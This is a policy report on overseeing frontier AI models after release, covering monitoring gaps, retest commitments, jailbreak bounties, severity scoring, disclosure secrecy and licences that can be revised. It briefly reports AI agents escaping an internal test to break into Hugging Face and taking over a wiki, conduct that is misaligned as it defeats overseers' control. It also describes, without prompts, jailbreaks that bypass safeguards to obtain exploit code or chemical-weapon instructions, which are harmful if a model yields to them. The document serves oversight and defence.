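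Keeping conversations longer creates risks, because thieves can steal them and courts can demand them. A reasonable compromise might be to record which tools the model used and how far it got, but not the text of the conversation. Testers would lose detail, but they could still see whether similar activity had happened before.

### What the developer cannot see

Under some business contracts, the developer keeps none of the customer's data. Classifiers can still check these conversations as they happen, but nobody can reconstruct a case afterwards. When a cloud company hosts the model, the records may be on its servers instead of the developer's. Rao and colleagues report that developers, hosts and the companies that build products on a model each have only part of the information. Privacy law and promises to customers can stop them from combining it.

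Open-weight models leave no central record of their use. One participant in the NIST workshops called them "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". A task can also involve several accounts or several companies' models, and each company then sees only part of it. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only how the attackers used Claude.

People who want to misuse a model have a reason to do so where nobody is monitoring them. The conversations a developer can read therefore probably contain less misuse than the rest, and finding no misuse in them is weak evidence that there is none elsewhere.

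Rao and colleagues list many other problems with monitoring. They distinguish gaps, where too little work has been done, from barriers, which are known obstacles.

| Area | Gaps | Barriers |
|---|---|---|
| All monitoring | No trusted standards for methods and tools; little direct view of models' properties; poor sharing of information | Differences between uses; variable results; privacy and security; rapid change; competition; little priority for transparency; paperwork; cost; too few experts |
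| Functions | No systematic comparison of models; no established baselines or thresholds | Detecting gradual decline; too few reliable answer keys; the effort of long-term tracking |
| Operations | Indirect costs | Logs scattered across many systems |
| Human factors | Little knowledge of who users are, what they intend and how they behave; too little research on how people and AI affect each other; underused usage data | The effort of collecting feedback |
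| Security | None listed separately | Detecting deceptive behaviour by models |
| Compliance | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of service | Complicated rules |
| Large-scale impacts | No settled measures of benefit; incident logs that miss widely spread harms | Following the effects of open-weight models |

The entry for security understates the field's problems, because many of them, such as how to report flaws, appear under all monitoring. For dangerous capabilities, the lack of baselines and thresholds may be the most serious gap. Workshop participants wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. Without such a threshold, an analyst who sees a model do something alarming has no rule for deciding whether it justifies a new test.

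Incentives make this worse. Participants complained that companies have little reason to report incidents, and that customers have to be willing to pay for monitoring. A developer has even less commercial reason to look for evidence that would force it to restrict its product.

### When developers promise to test again

Rao and colleagues list as open questions what should trigger a new test and when testers can stop. Repeating exactly the same test on an unchanged model is nearly pointless, since the score will be about the same. A useful retest includes what people have learned since release, such as better scaffolding, and what monitoring has shown about how people use the model.

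Most large developers have published a safety framework, which sets out how they will test for severe risks and respond to them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these and finds that nine address how often to test. The table below combines its comparison with two newer documents, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

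| Developer | When it tests or reviews a released model | Does this cover an unchanged model? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Screens it at least every six months, to account for better fine-tuning and tools | Yes |
| Naver | Aims to test for loss of control every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | Yes |
| Anthropic | Publishes a report on the risks of all its public models every three to six months | Yes, but with no set interval for new tests |
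| OpenAI | May run lighter tests after an update or if the risk seems to have changed | At its discretion |
| Google DeepMind | Reassesses later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or perform much better | Not explicitly |
| Amazon | Tests again before major updates | Not explicitly |

Microsoft's promise fits the problem best because it covers models that become more dangerous while their parameters stay the same. The six-monthly check is only a screening, though, followed by a deeper assessment if the model shows frontier capabilities.

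Anthropic used to have a similar rule. The version of its policy that METR quotes required a comprehensive assessment after six months of progress in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. The company used calendar time because it had no good way to measure that progress. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version requires each risk report to include capability tests and their results for every model it covers, but the sections on these reports set no deadline for repeating the tests. Anthropic does promise to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. A report that relied on year-old results would arguably break that promise, but the breach would be hard to prove.

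OpenAI treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is a good reason to test again. But it says only that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it has reason to think that a model's risk has materially changed. For models under the European Union's AI Act, it says it will update its formal risk report if something, such as a serious incident, seriously undermines the case for accepting the risk. This is one of the few written links between an incident and a new assessment.

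OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, but it may not know whether they have without a new test. It can also skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That saves work, but the older model may stay on sale without an updated report.

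OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* commits the company to reassess its safeguards when new evidence emerges. This commitment may soon change, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was going to revise its framework.

### How the promises score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%. Several criteria concern what happens after release.

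| Criterion | Best score | Companies at 10% or below |
|---|---|---|
| Says how often it will test capabilities | 100% (Anthropic) | 7 of 12 |
| Accounts for improvements made after training | 50% (Anthropic and Microsoft) | 7 of 12 |
| Watches for outside changes, such as cheaper ways to draw out abilities | 50% (Google DeepMind) | 10 of 12 |
| Has a process for finding new kinds of risk after release | 50% (Meta and Cohere) | 9 of 12 |
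| Adds newly found risks to its risk models | 75% (Meta) | 10 of 12 |

The last two rows are the closest to what a revisable licence would need, and most companies score close to zero on them. Meta did best because it allows for entirely new areas of risk and promises to design tests for them. But Stelling and colleagues point out that its process starts only when a model can carry out a whole threat scenario, so it could miss a dangerous capability that covers only part of one.

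These scores measure companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic got full marks for the frequency of its tests because its policy set both a time limit and a computing threshold, but it replaced that policy about two months later.

A firmer commitment could name the events that require a new test within a fixed time. These could include a confirmed misuse in which the model completed a step it had failed before release, a published method that clearly improves similar models, and six months without a test. Testers could begin with a small set of tasks and repeat the full assessment only if the model does clearly better than before.

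They would also have to define "clearly better", because scores vary from run to run. Suppose testers repeat 71 tasks with new tools, running each once, and the model solves ten tasks that it failed before and fails two that it had solved. If the tools made no difference, each of the twelve changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence of a real improvement. With an eight-to-four split, the testers would need more runs, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 39% of the time. Since a needless retest takes only computing time and some weeks of work, a developer can reasonably order one on much weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw a model.

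## Bounties and reports from outside researchers

Software companies often pay outsiders who find security flaws and report them privately, an arrangement called a bug bounty. AI developers have copied it, and outsiders may well find things that do not show up in a developer's own tests or usage logs. A safeguard bounty rewards someone who gets a model to do something its developer tried to block, while a capability bounty would reward someone who shows that a model can do something dangerous that its developer did not know about. The search for missed capabilities needs capability bounties, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which run the main programmes, seems to have offered one.

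### What the programmes pay for

In July 2025 OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer ten questions, set by OpenAI, about biological and chemical dangers. A participant who found an unforeseen ability but did not get the ten answers could receive at most a discretionary award. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the offer a month later, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the ten questions to five. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing programme and doubled the top reward.

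OpenAI (2026) opened a broader Safety Bug Bounty to the public in March, but it excludes jailbreaks. It mostly covers AI agents that attackers can hijack or that take harmful actions, leaks of company secrets, and ways around account controls. The reward for reporting harmful actions by agents is probably the closest to a capability bounty, since an agent might do something that nobody knew it could do. OpenAI may also pay for other flaws case by case if they can be fixed in discrete steps, but newly found capabilities usually cannot be. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the top reward as $7,500.

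Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes an invitation-only bounty for universal jailbreaks on weapons topics. Participants attacked classifiers that the company had not yet released, and a successor programme targeted Claude Opus 4. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026, it added a programme for hacking-related jailbreaks on HackerOne, a site that handles such reports for many companies. The new programme pays nothing but is open to anyone, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026).

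| Programme | Who can take part | What counts | Top reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI biology bounties, July and August 2025 | Invited or accepted applicants | One prompt that gets all ten set questions answered | $25,000 | Covers prompts, answers, findings and messages |
| OpenAI biology bounty for GPT-5.5, from April 2026 | Invited or accepted applicants | The same, with five questions | $25,000, later $50,000 | The same |
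| OpenAI ongoing biology bounty, from July 2026 | Accepted applicants | A universal jailbreak that beats OpenAI's set challenge | $50,000 | Confidentiality agreement |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, from March 2026 | The public | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaked secrets, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Same rules as OpenAI's security bounty |
| Anthropic weapons bounty, from May 2025 | Invited applicants | A universal jailbreak on weapons topics | $25,000 | Under the 2026 terms, no disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
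| Anthropic programme for Fable 5, from July 2026 | Anyone | Jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking | None | No agreement, but participants coordinate publication with Anthropic |

The companies have published few results. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version of its classifiers, and that none found a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. By the rule of three, at 95% confidence, up to about 1.6% of similar participants could still succeed in the same time, which averaged only about 16 hours each. OpenAI gave no results from earlier rounds when it doubled its biology reward, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone had won, or whether OpenAI was paying more because too few people were trying.

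### Why nobody pays for capabilities

The closest precedent for a capability bounty is probably the British AISI's offer in November 2024 to pay outsiders for new tests of dangerous capabilities and for better agent scaffolding. The offer covered tools for finding capabilities, but not discoveries about models already on sale.

Developers have a reason to prefer bounties for breaking safeguards over bounties for finding dangerous capabilities. They can usually fix a jailbreak within days or weeks, and a safeguard bounty that nobody wins is good publicity. A newly found capability could give them a reason to restrict their own product.

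Capability bounties would also be hard to run. To decide whether a discovery is new, the judges need to know what the developer had already found, and developers do not publish all their test results. A developer could address this by publishing a list of tasks it believes the model can't do and rewarding the first person to show otherwise, but attackers would then know what to aim for. The bounty would also pay people to invent better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, and those methods might work on open-weight models that nobody can restrict. Using harmless tasks as stand-ins would reduce this risk. For example, a developer could ask participants to break into a simulated network or plan the production of a harmless microbe about as difficult to make as a dangerous one.

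The size of the reward matters more for finding hidden capabilities than for finding jailbreaks. If one of the 183 participants in Anthropic's early bounty had won the top prize of $15,000, the group would have earned an average of about $5 an hour. With OpenAI's current top biology reward of $50,000, the average would have been less than $17 an hour. These rewards probably attract people who enjoy the work, want the credit or think they are much better at it than everyone else. Finding a hidden capability can cost far more than finding a jailbreak. The attack on the weakened AES cipher took roughly $100,000 of computation, twice OpenAI's top biology reward, and nobody knew in advance that it would succeed. A capability bounty would therefore need to offer free computing time as well as a prize.

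Higher rewards could also keep some jailbreaks off the black market. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that researchers may sell the jailbreaks they find if they have no legitimate, well-paid way to report them. Anthropic says in an account of its safeguards that it hires outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. But no company can outbid every criminal or government, and a very large reward would also attract many poor reports that someone would have to read.

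### One report, from claim to fix

Suppose a researcher discovers a way of phrasing requests that gets a public model to find a serious flaw in a widely used file-sharing program and write code that exploits it. She tests the code only on her own copy of the program, on a computer with no network connection. Her report gives the model version, the date, the full prompts and the results of ten attempts, eight of which worked.

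The developer's staff repeat the attempt from a new account on an isolated network. It succeeds in 40 of 50 runs, so the report is clearly genuine. A much lower success rate could still matter. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires an attack that hijacks an agent to work at least half the time. That rule is sensible for faults that affect ordinary users, but someone who wants a working exploit can keep trying. If a method works once in 20 attempts on average, 59 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

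A report about biological capabilities is harder to check, because nobody should make a pathogen to find out whether a model's instructions work. Experts have to judge the model's answer or have someone carry out a harmless part of the procedure.

Next, the staff give the same task to weaker models and to ordinary security tools. Anthropic made this comparison when Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and found that less capable models could do the same work. A fair comparison gives the weaker model only what the researcher gave the stronger one. If testers show it the exact file that contains the flaw, they have already done much of the searching, which can decide the result.

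A licensing authority would also need to know whether the model had completed work this difficult in the developer's tests before release. If it hadn't, the risk assessment needs correcting, even if the developer blocks the researcher's method immediately.

The company then scores the jailbreak, pays the researcher if the programme offers money, and fixes the safeguard. A filter that stops only the researcher's exact wording gives little protection, so the staff write many variations, retrain the classifier on them and check how many ordinary requests it now blocks. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong answer because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They are probably right about many jailbreaks, but even a perfect filter would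 leave the ability in the model.

Finally, the company may tell the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promises to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify officials and share the new safeguards so that others can test them, but it sets no deadline. Some laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already happened. Our researcher has harmed nobody, so her report would probably fall outside that definition.

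### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a system for grading jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws. Anthropic later published a fuller version with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It still called this version an early draft, and no later one seems to have appeared.

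The framework has four criteria. The scores below are for the invented report, with every criterion assumed to run from 0 to 4 for simplicity.

| Criterion | What it measures | The invented report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | No scanner or weaker model finds the flaw, and the result would save an expert weeks | 3 |
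| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks the method works on | It also works on 12 of 20 other programs | 3 |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into an attack | It usually works, after an hour of careful prompting | 2 |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the method | It took the researcher months to find, and she has told only the developer | 0 |

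The total is 8 out of 16, presumably somewhere in the middle of the scale. If someone posts the method online, discoverability rises to 4 and the total to 12, even though the model has not changed. The developer can raise the final level above the one set by the total, for instance if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but cannot lower it.

A score of zero on capability gain ends the process and makes the jailbreak informational, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell in December 2021, before anyone else could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

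Scoring a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do is reasonable for deciding which reports to deal with first, but it has a serious weakness as a guide to licensing. If five companies sell models with the same dangerous ability, a jailbreak of any one adds little to what attackers can already get from the other four, so all five could score near zero. Each company could then truthfully call its jailbreak minor, while the ability remained available to anyone who picked the model with the weakest safeguards.

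The framework also compares the jailbroken model with other tools, not with the developer's earlier estimate of what the model could do. A jailbreak can therefore be rated severe even if the developer had already measured the ability it exposes precisely, or mild even if nobody expected that ability. An authority would need a separate entry on the form to record whether the finding contradicts the risk assessment. The framework covers only hacking, so it can't be used for a report about pathogens.

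### The developer as judge

Under all these programmes, the company that built the model decides whether a report counts. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an outside hacker claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with a prompt in the week of its release, and that Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic may have been right, since people often announce jailbreaks that produce nothing dangerous, but it was judging a claim about a product it had just launched.

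Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments. They write that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are and set their own timetables for repairs. They want developers to publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to publish how often it did so. This seems a modest request, since the developer would keep control of its product, and it would at least let outsiders see a pattern of low grades.

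Other companies offer less. Where Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) have disclosure programmes, they exclude jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a variety of outside testers. It still gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind only a C+ each in that category.

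### Legal risk and secrecy

Someone who tests a model for dangerous answers usually breaks its terms of use, so the developer could close their account or, in principle, sue. Companies often offer security researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith work. The May 2026 rules of Anthropic's ordinary security bounty contain one, but Anthropic alone decides who has acted in good faith. The bounty also excludes jailbreaks, though it gives an email address for reporting them. A cautious researcher could therefore reasonably conclude that the promise does not protect them.

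Confidentiality agreements can also stop researchers from warning others about what they find. Some secrecy is justified, because a good report contains a working method and perhaps the dangerous answer itself, and publishing either before the developer fixes the flaw would help attackers. But the agreements for the biology bounties go well beyond this purpose, because they have no end date and, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave read them, prevent participants from telling governments or other developers. If a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, the researcher may not be free to warn the competitor. A regulator may learn of a discovery only if the company, which could face restrictions as a result, decides to share it.

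A narrower agreement could keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret permanently, but let the researcher describe the finding in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. It could also let her inform governments and other affected companies immediately. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 already comes close to this, but only for hacking, where a leak is probably easier to contain than one about a pathogen.

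*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a shared system in which researchers would describe flaws on a standard form and developers would run broad disclosure programmes that protected good-faith researchers from legal action. A coordination centre would send each report to everyone it affected, including companies whose models had the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would also grade the reports itself, pay rewards from a fund supplied by the developers and publish how long each company takes to repair a jailbreak. Those repair times would be some of the first public data on part of the feedback lag.

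Software security already has a clearinghouse for reports of flaws. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center in the United States has taken these reports, coordinated repairs among the affected companies and then published advisories. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the centre's process. Developers can still choose not to cooperate. A clearinghouse for AI would also hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, which would make it a target for theft, so it would need better security than most nonprofits can afford.

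Reports from people catch things that automated monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Many of these were presumably ordinary service faults, which customers notice quickly, so the share may be quite different for dangerous capabilities. They also note that AI has no widely used system for reporting near misses, though other high-risk industries routinely collect such reports. A jailbreak that someone reports before anyone misuses it is an example of a near miss.

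### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some outside evaluators standing access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

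OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. As written, these terms are better than METR's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when OpenAI could block some of METR's conclusions.

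Unlike a bounty hunter, an embedded evaluator could compare a discovery with the developer's internal test results and see whether the company already knew about it. If companies let these evaluators read outside reports, the evaluators could also settle disputes over severity without giving dangerous details to anyone new. But a few evaluators will think of far fewer attacks than thousands of outsiders, so companies would still need an open channel for reports.

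The effect of these publication rights will depend on how the companies use their exceptions. A two-week delay while engineers repair a safeguard is easy to defend, but after a delay of several months, a restriction could come too late to help. A redaction can also remove the one detail a regulator needs, unless the evaluator may share it privately. The comparison with bank examiners makes this oversight look stronger than it is, because examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR and the others can only report what they find.

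## Licences that can be revised after release

Unlike the evaluators now working inside AI companies, a licensing authority could order a company to act on a newly discovered capability. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) suggested that licences require developers to watch for unknown capabilities and report them, but he did not draft such a condition. The wording matters because, under a vague licence, the model stays on sale while people argue about whether a discovery requires any change.

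### What the licence has to settle

A licence should state the evidence it rests on. If an authority approves a model because it failed to break into company networks in a test, the licence should name the test, the model version, the tools, the token budget and the number of attempts. Otherwise the developer can claim that the original assessment allowed for any capability discovered later. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), similarly requires companies that sign it to explain why a model's risks are acceptable and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If the list is honest, those conditions can serve as triggers for reviewing the licence.

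Reporting duties need a deadline with a clear starting point. If a 72-hour deadline starts when the company has "confirmed" a finding, the company can delay reporting for months, because it decides when the finding is confirmed. If the deadline starts when the company receives credible evidence, the authority will get more false alarms, but each one takes up only a few hours of an official's time.

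Assigning the burden of proof after release is difficult. Before release, the developer has to show that its model is safe enough. If the authority has to prove danger before restricting a released model, it needs logs and test results that only the developer holds. A reasonable compromise is to ask whoever reports a new capability to show only that it contradicts the evidence behind the licence, and then ask the developer to show that the model still meets the standard. Nobody can prove that a model is incapable of something, so the standard should be something developers can demonstrate, such as safeguards that hold against a set amount of effort by independent attackers.

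The authority also needs several possible responses, because an authority that can only withdraw a model will rarely dare to do it.

| Response | Evidence that could justify it | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test | One credible report | None |
| Add monitoring or tighten a filter | A confirmed finding that is hard to exploit | More refused requests |
| Limit certain tools or subjects to vetted users | A confirmed finding that contradicts the licence | Some lose a feature |
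| Suspend the model | A serious danger that narrower limits would not stop | Everyone has to switch models for a time |
| Withdraw the licence and recall copies held by partners | A danger the developer cannot repair | Permanent loss of the model |

If an appeal lifts a restriction automatically, developers will appeal even when they expect to lose, because every week of delay is worth money. If the restriction stays in force during the appeal, a mistaken restriction can do damage until the appeal is decided, so the appeal has to be quick. The licence should also state what evidence would end the restriction. Otherwise a temporary restriction can become permanent, and the developer doesn't know what it must show to have it lifted.

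### A sample condition and one discovery

A condition on network attacks might read as follows. All the numbers are invented.

1. Basis: The authority grants this licence because the model, with its safeguards off, completed the reference attack in none of 20 attempts of up to 50 million tokens each.
2. Report: The developer informs the authority within 72 hours of receiving credible evidence that the model can complete the attack, whether or not anyone has come to harm.
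3. Interim limit: Within five days of receiving the evidence, the developer tries the reported method 20 times. If any attempt succeeds, only vetted users keep access to long-running network tasks.
4. Retest: An independent evaluator repeats the test with the new method by day 15.
5. Burden of proof: If the retest confirms the finding, the developer has until day 30 to show that its safeguards keep the attack out of unvetted users' reach. If it cannot, the interim limit becomes a term of the licence.
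6. Appeal: An independent panel decides any appeal within ten working days. The limit stays in force meanwhile.
7. Reinstatement: The limit ends when an evaluator has made 300 attempts on the public version, using the new method and variations on it, without success.

Suppose the model has been on sale for 100 days when a university group with vetted access sends the developer a new scaffold that enabled the model to complete the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The developer informs the authority on the third day after receiving the scaffold. On the fifth day, the developer's own trial succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts, so it imposes the interim limit.

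One success would have been enough to justify the decision, because the licence rested on the belief that the model could not do this. The scaffold may not have helped, since a model that already had a 5% chance of success on each attempt would still have had a 36% chance of failing all 20 attempts before release, but the decision is the same either way.

By day 15 the evaluator has completed the attack in 9 of 40 attempts. The developer replies that the public version's classifier blocks four attempts in five. An attacker would then succeed in about 4.5% of attempts and have a 90% chance of at least one success in 50. The limit becomes a term of the licence unless the developer can show that it closes accounts long before the fiftieth attempt.

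Reinstatement requires 300 attempts because 60 would be too few. By the rule of three, if all 60 failed, the success rate could still be as high as 5%, which is higher than the rate the authority has just rejected. After 300 failures, the upper bound is 1%. Most of these attempts should be short, since the classifier would stop them early.

In this example the feedback lag is 105 days, and the licence's deadlines govern only the last five. Better monitoring, bounties and scheduled retests might have shortened the first hundred. A licence can require those measures too, but it can't set a deadline for discovering a dangerous capability.

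### How nuclear regulators revise a licence

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a long history of changing the terms on which existing power plants operate. In May 2025, President Trump ordered it to rewrite its regulations, but its established rules remain a useful model.

A nuclear plant operator has to notify the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency. Less urgent events have deadlines of four or eight hours, and many also require a written report within 60 days. One eight-hour category applies even without an accident, when a plant is in an "unanalyzed condition" that significantly degrades safety. If an engineer realises from the drawings that a single flood could disable both backup pumps, the operator may have to report it within eight hours, even if the site has never flooded. This rule is probably the closest existing equivalent to a duty to report a newly found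 AI capability.

Operators can make small changes to a plant without permission, but they need a licence amendment for larger ones, such as those that could make a new type of accident possible. The NRC publishes the application, and people whose interests the amendment would affect can ask for a hearing. The NRC can approve the amendment before the hearing if it finds that the change would not significantly increase the risk of known accidents, create the possibility of a new kind of accident or significantly reduce a safety margin. An AI authority could divide changes the same way. A developer could retrain a classifier without asking, but would need an amendment before giving the model a tool that made a new kind of misuse possible.

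When the NRC itself wants to impose a new requirement on an existing plant, the backfit rule normally makes it show that the change would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. The NRC can skip this test if the plant is breaking its existing obligations, or if the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. A federal appeals court struck down the first version of the rule in 1987 because the wording could have let the NRC consider cost even when setting that minimum level of protection. The NRC issued a corrected version the next year.

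After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, the NRC considered changes by both routes. A year after the accident, it ordered American plants to prepare portable equipment for a disaster that cut off their power. It considered this necessary for adequate protection, so the cost test did not apply. NRC staff also wanted filters on the vents of reactors similar to those at Fukushima. Their figures did not show that the benefits exceeded the costs, and they relied on advantages that were harder to measure, such as another line of defence. In 2013 the commissioners asked for more work instead of ordering the filters, and in 2015 they dropped the idea.

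A cost test would be much harder to apply to AI. Suppose a new filter costs a developer $80 million a year in lost business and halves the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack. If the chance without the filter is 1%, the filter prevents $50 million of expected damage a year and fails the test. If the chance is 4%, it prevents $200 million and passes. Nobody can currently tell a 1% chance from a 4% chance, so the side that has to prove its case will usually lose.

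The exceptions to the backfit rule seem more useful for AI than its cost test. If a discovery contradicts the evidence behind a licence, the authority should be able to restore the original level of safety without a cost test. If the authority wants more safety than it asked for at release, it should have to justify the cost. This would give developers some protection from endless new demands without making the public accept a danger that the licence never allowed.

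The comparison with nuclear reactors has limits. The United States has fewer than a hundred working power reactors, which run for decades and can't be copied the way a downloadable model can. A four-year argument about a filter is tolerable for a plant that will run for another thirty years, but a frontier model may have had several successors by the time such an argument is settled.

### What the EU can do

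Companies can sell AI models in the European Union without a licence, but the AI Act gives the European Commission powers over the models once they are on sale. The strictest duties apply to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. *Article 55* (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these providers to test and secure their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

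Four more articles in the European Commission's online text of the Act set out increasingly strong powers. Under *Article 90*, a panel of scientific experts can alert the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, when it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. *Article 91* lets the Commission demand documents. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate the model, appoint outside experts to do so and request access, including to source code. *Article 93* lets the Commission request safeguards or ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing.

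The Commission can take any of these steps even if the model has harmed no one. It needs a "serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation to demand safeguards, but to request a restriction or recall it only has to find that step necessary and appropriate. The provider has procedural rights, which Mishcon de Reya's page on *Article 94* traces to an earlier EU regulation on product safety. That regulation normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases.

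The EU's powers therefore cover a discovered capability even if it has harmed no one. But the Commission might not hear about it in time, because the Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with Article 55, sets firm reporting deadlines only for serious incidents.

| What the model contributed to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
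| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time allowed for reporting starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of involvement is enough to require a report. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

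For a capability that nobody has misused, the Code relies on updates to the company's risk report. The grounds for an update are broad and include new tools, more computing power per task, better testing methods, and near misses involving the company's model or a similar one. If one company's model nearly causes a disaster, competitors may have to reopen their own assessments. A licence for a single model could easily lack such a requirement.

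But the company only has to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". It then has five business days after its managers approve the update to send it to the AI Office, or in some cases up to 15 business days more if it sends an interim report first. Two companies that made the same discovery on the same day could therefore report it three months apart and both argue that they had complied with the Code.

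The Code also gives some outside evaluators better terms than the biology bounties do. Companies must offer an adequate number of them free access to the model, normally including the version with the fewest safeguards, and must not retaliate against those who follow the rules. A company can block publication for more than 30 business days only in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. An evaluator could therefore tell the AI Office about a capability that the company was still discussing internally.

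### When is a discovery an incident?

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. The definition, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights law. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face, when its models escaped an internal test, but that companies may not have to report future incidents. A definition based on damage makes the duty to report partly a matter of luck, because a model can do the same dangerous thing twice and cause serious harm only once.

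In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed, so the case hardly seems to meet the legal definition of a serious incident. He suggests that the Code made reporting easier because it does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That may be so, but OpenAI was already under heavy public scrutiny, and a less prominent company might not have reported the incident.

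One common proposal is for incident reporting to cover near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents as events that caused harm or could have done so. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) proposes compulsory reporting of near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases and rules on which data companies must keep.

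These would be clear improvements, but they don't quite cover a newly found capability. If a researcher gets a model to write a working exploit on a computer with no network connection, the experiment could not have led to a serious incident, so lawyers could dispute whether it was a near miss. The NRC's "unanalyzed condition" avoids this problem because the operator's duty to report depends on what it has learned about the plant. A similar rule for AI would require a report whenever credible evidence contradicted the risk assessment.

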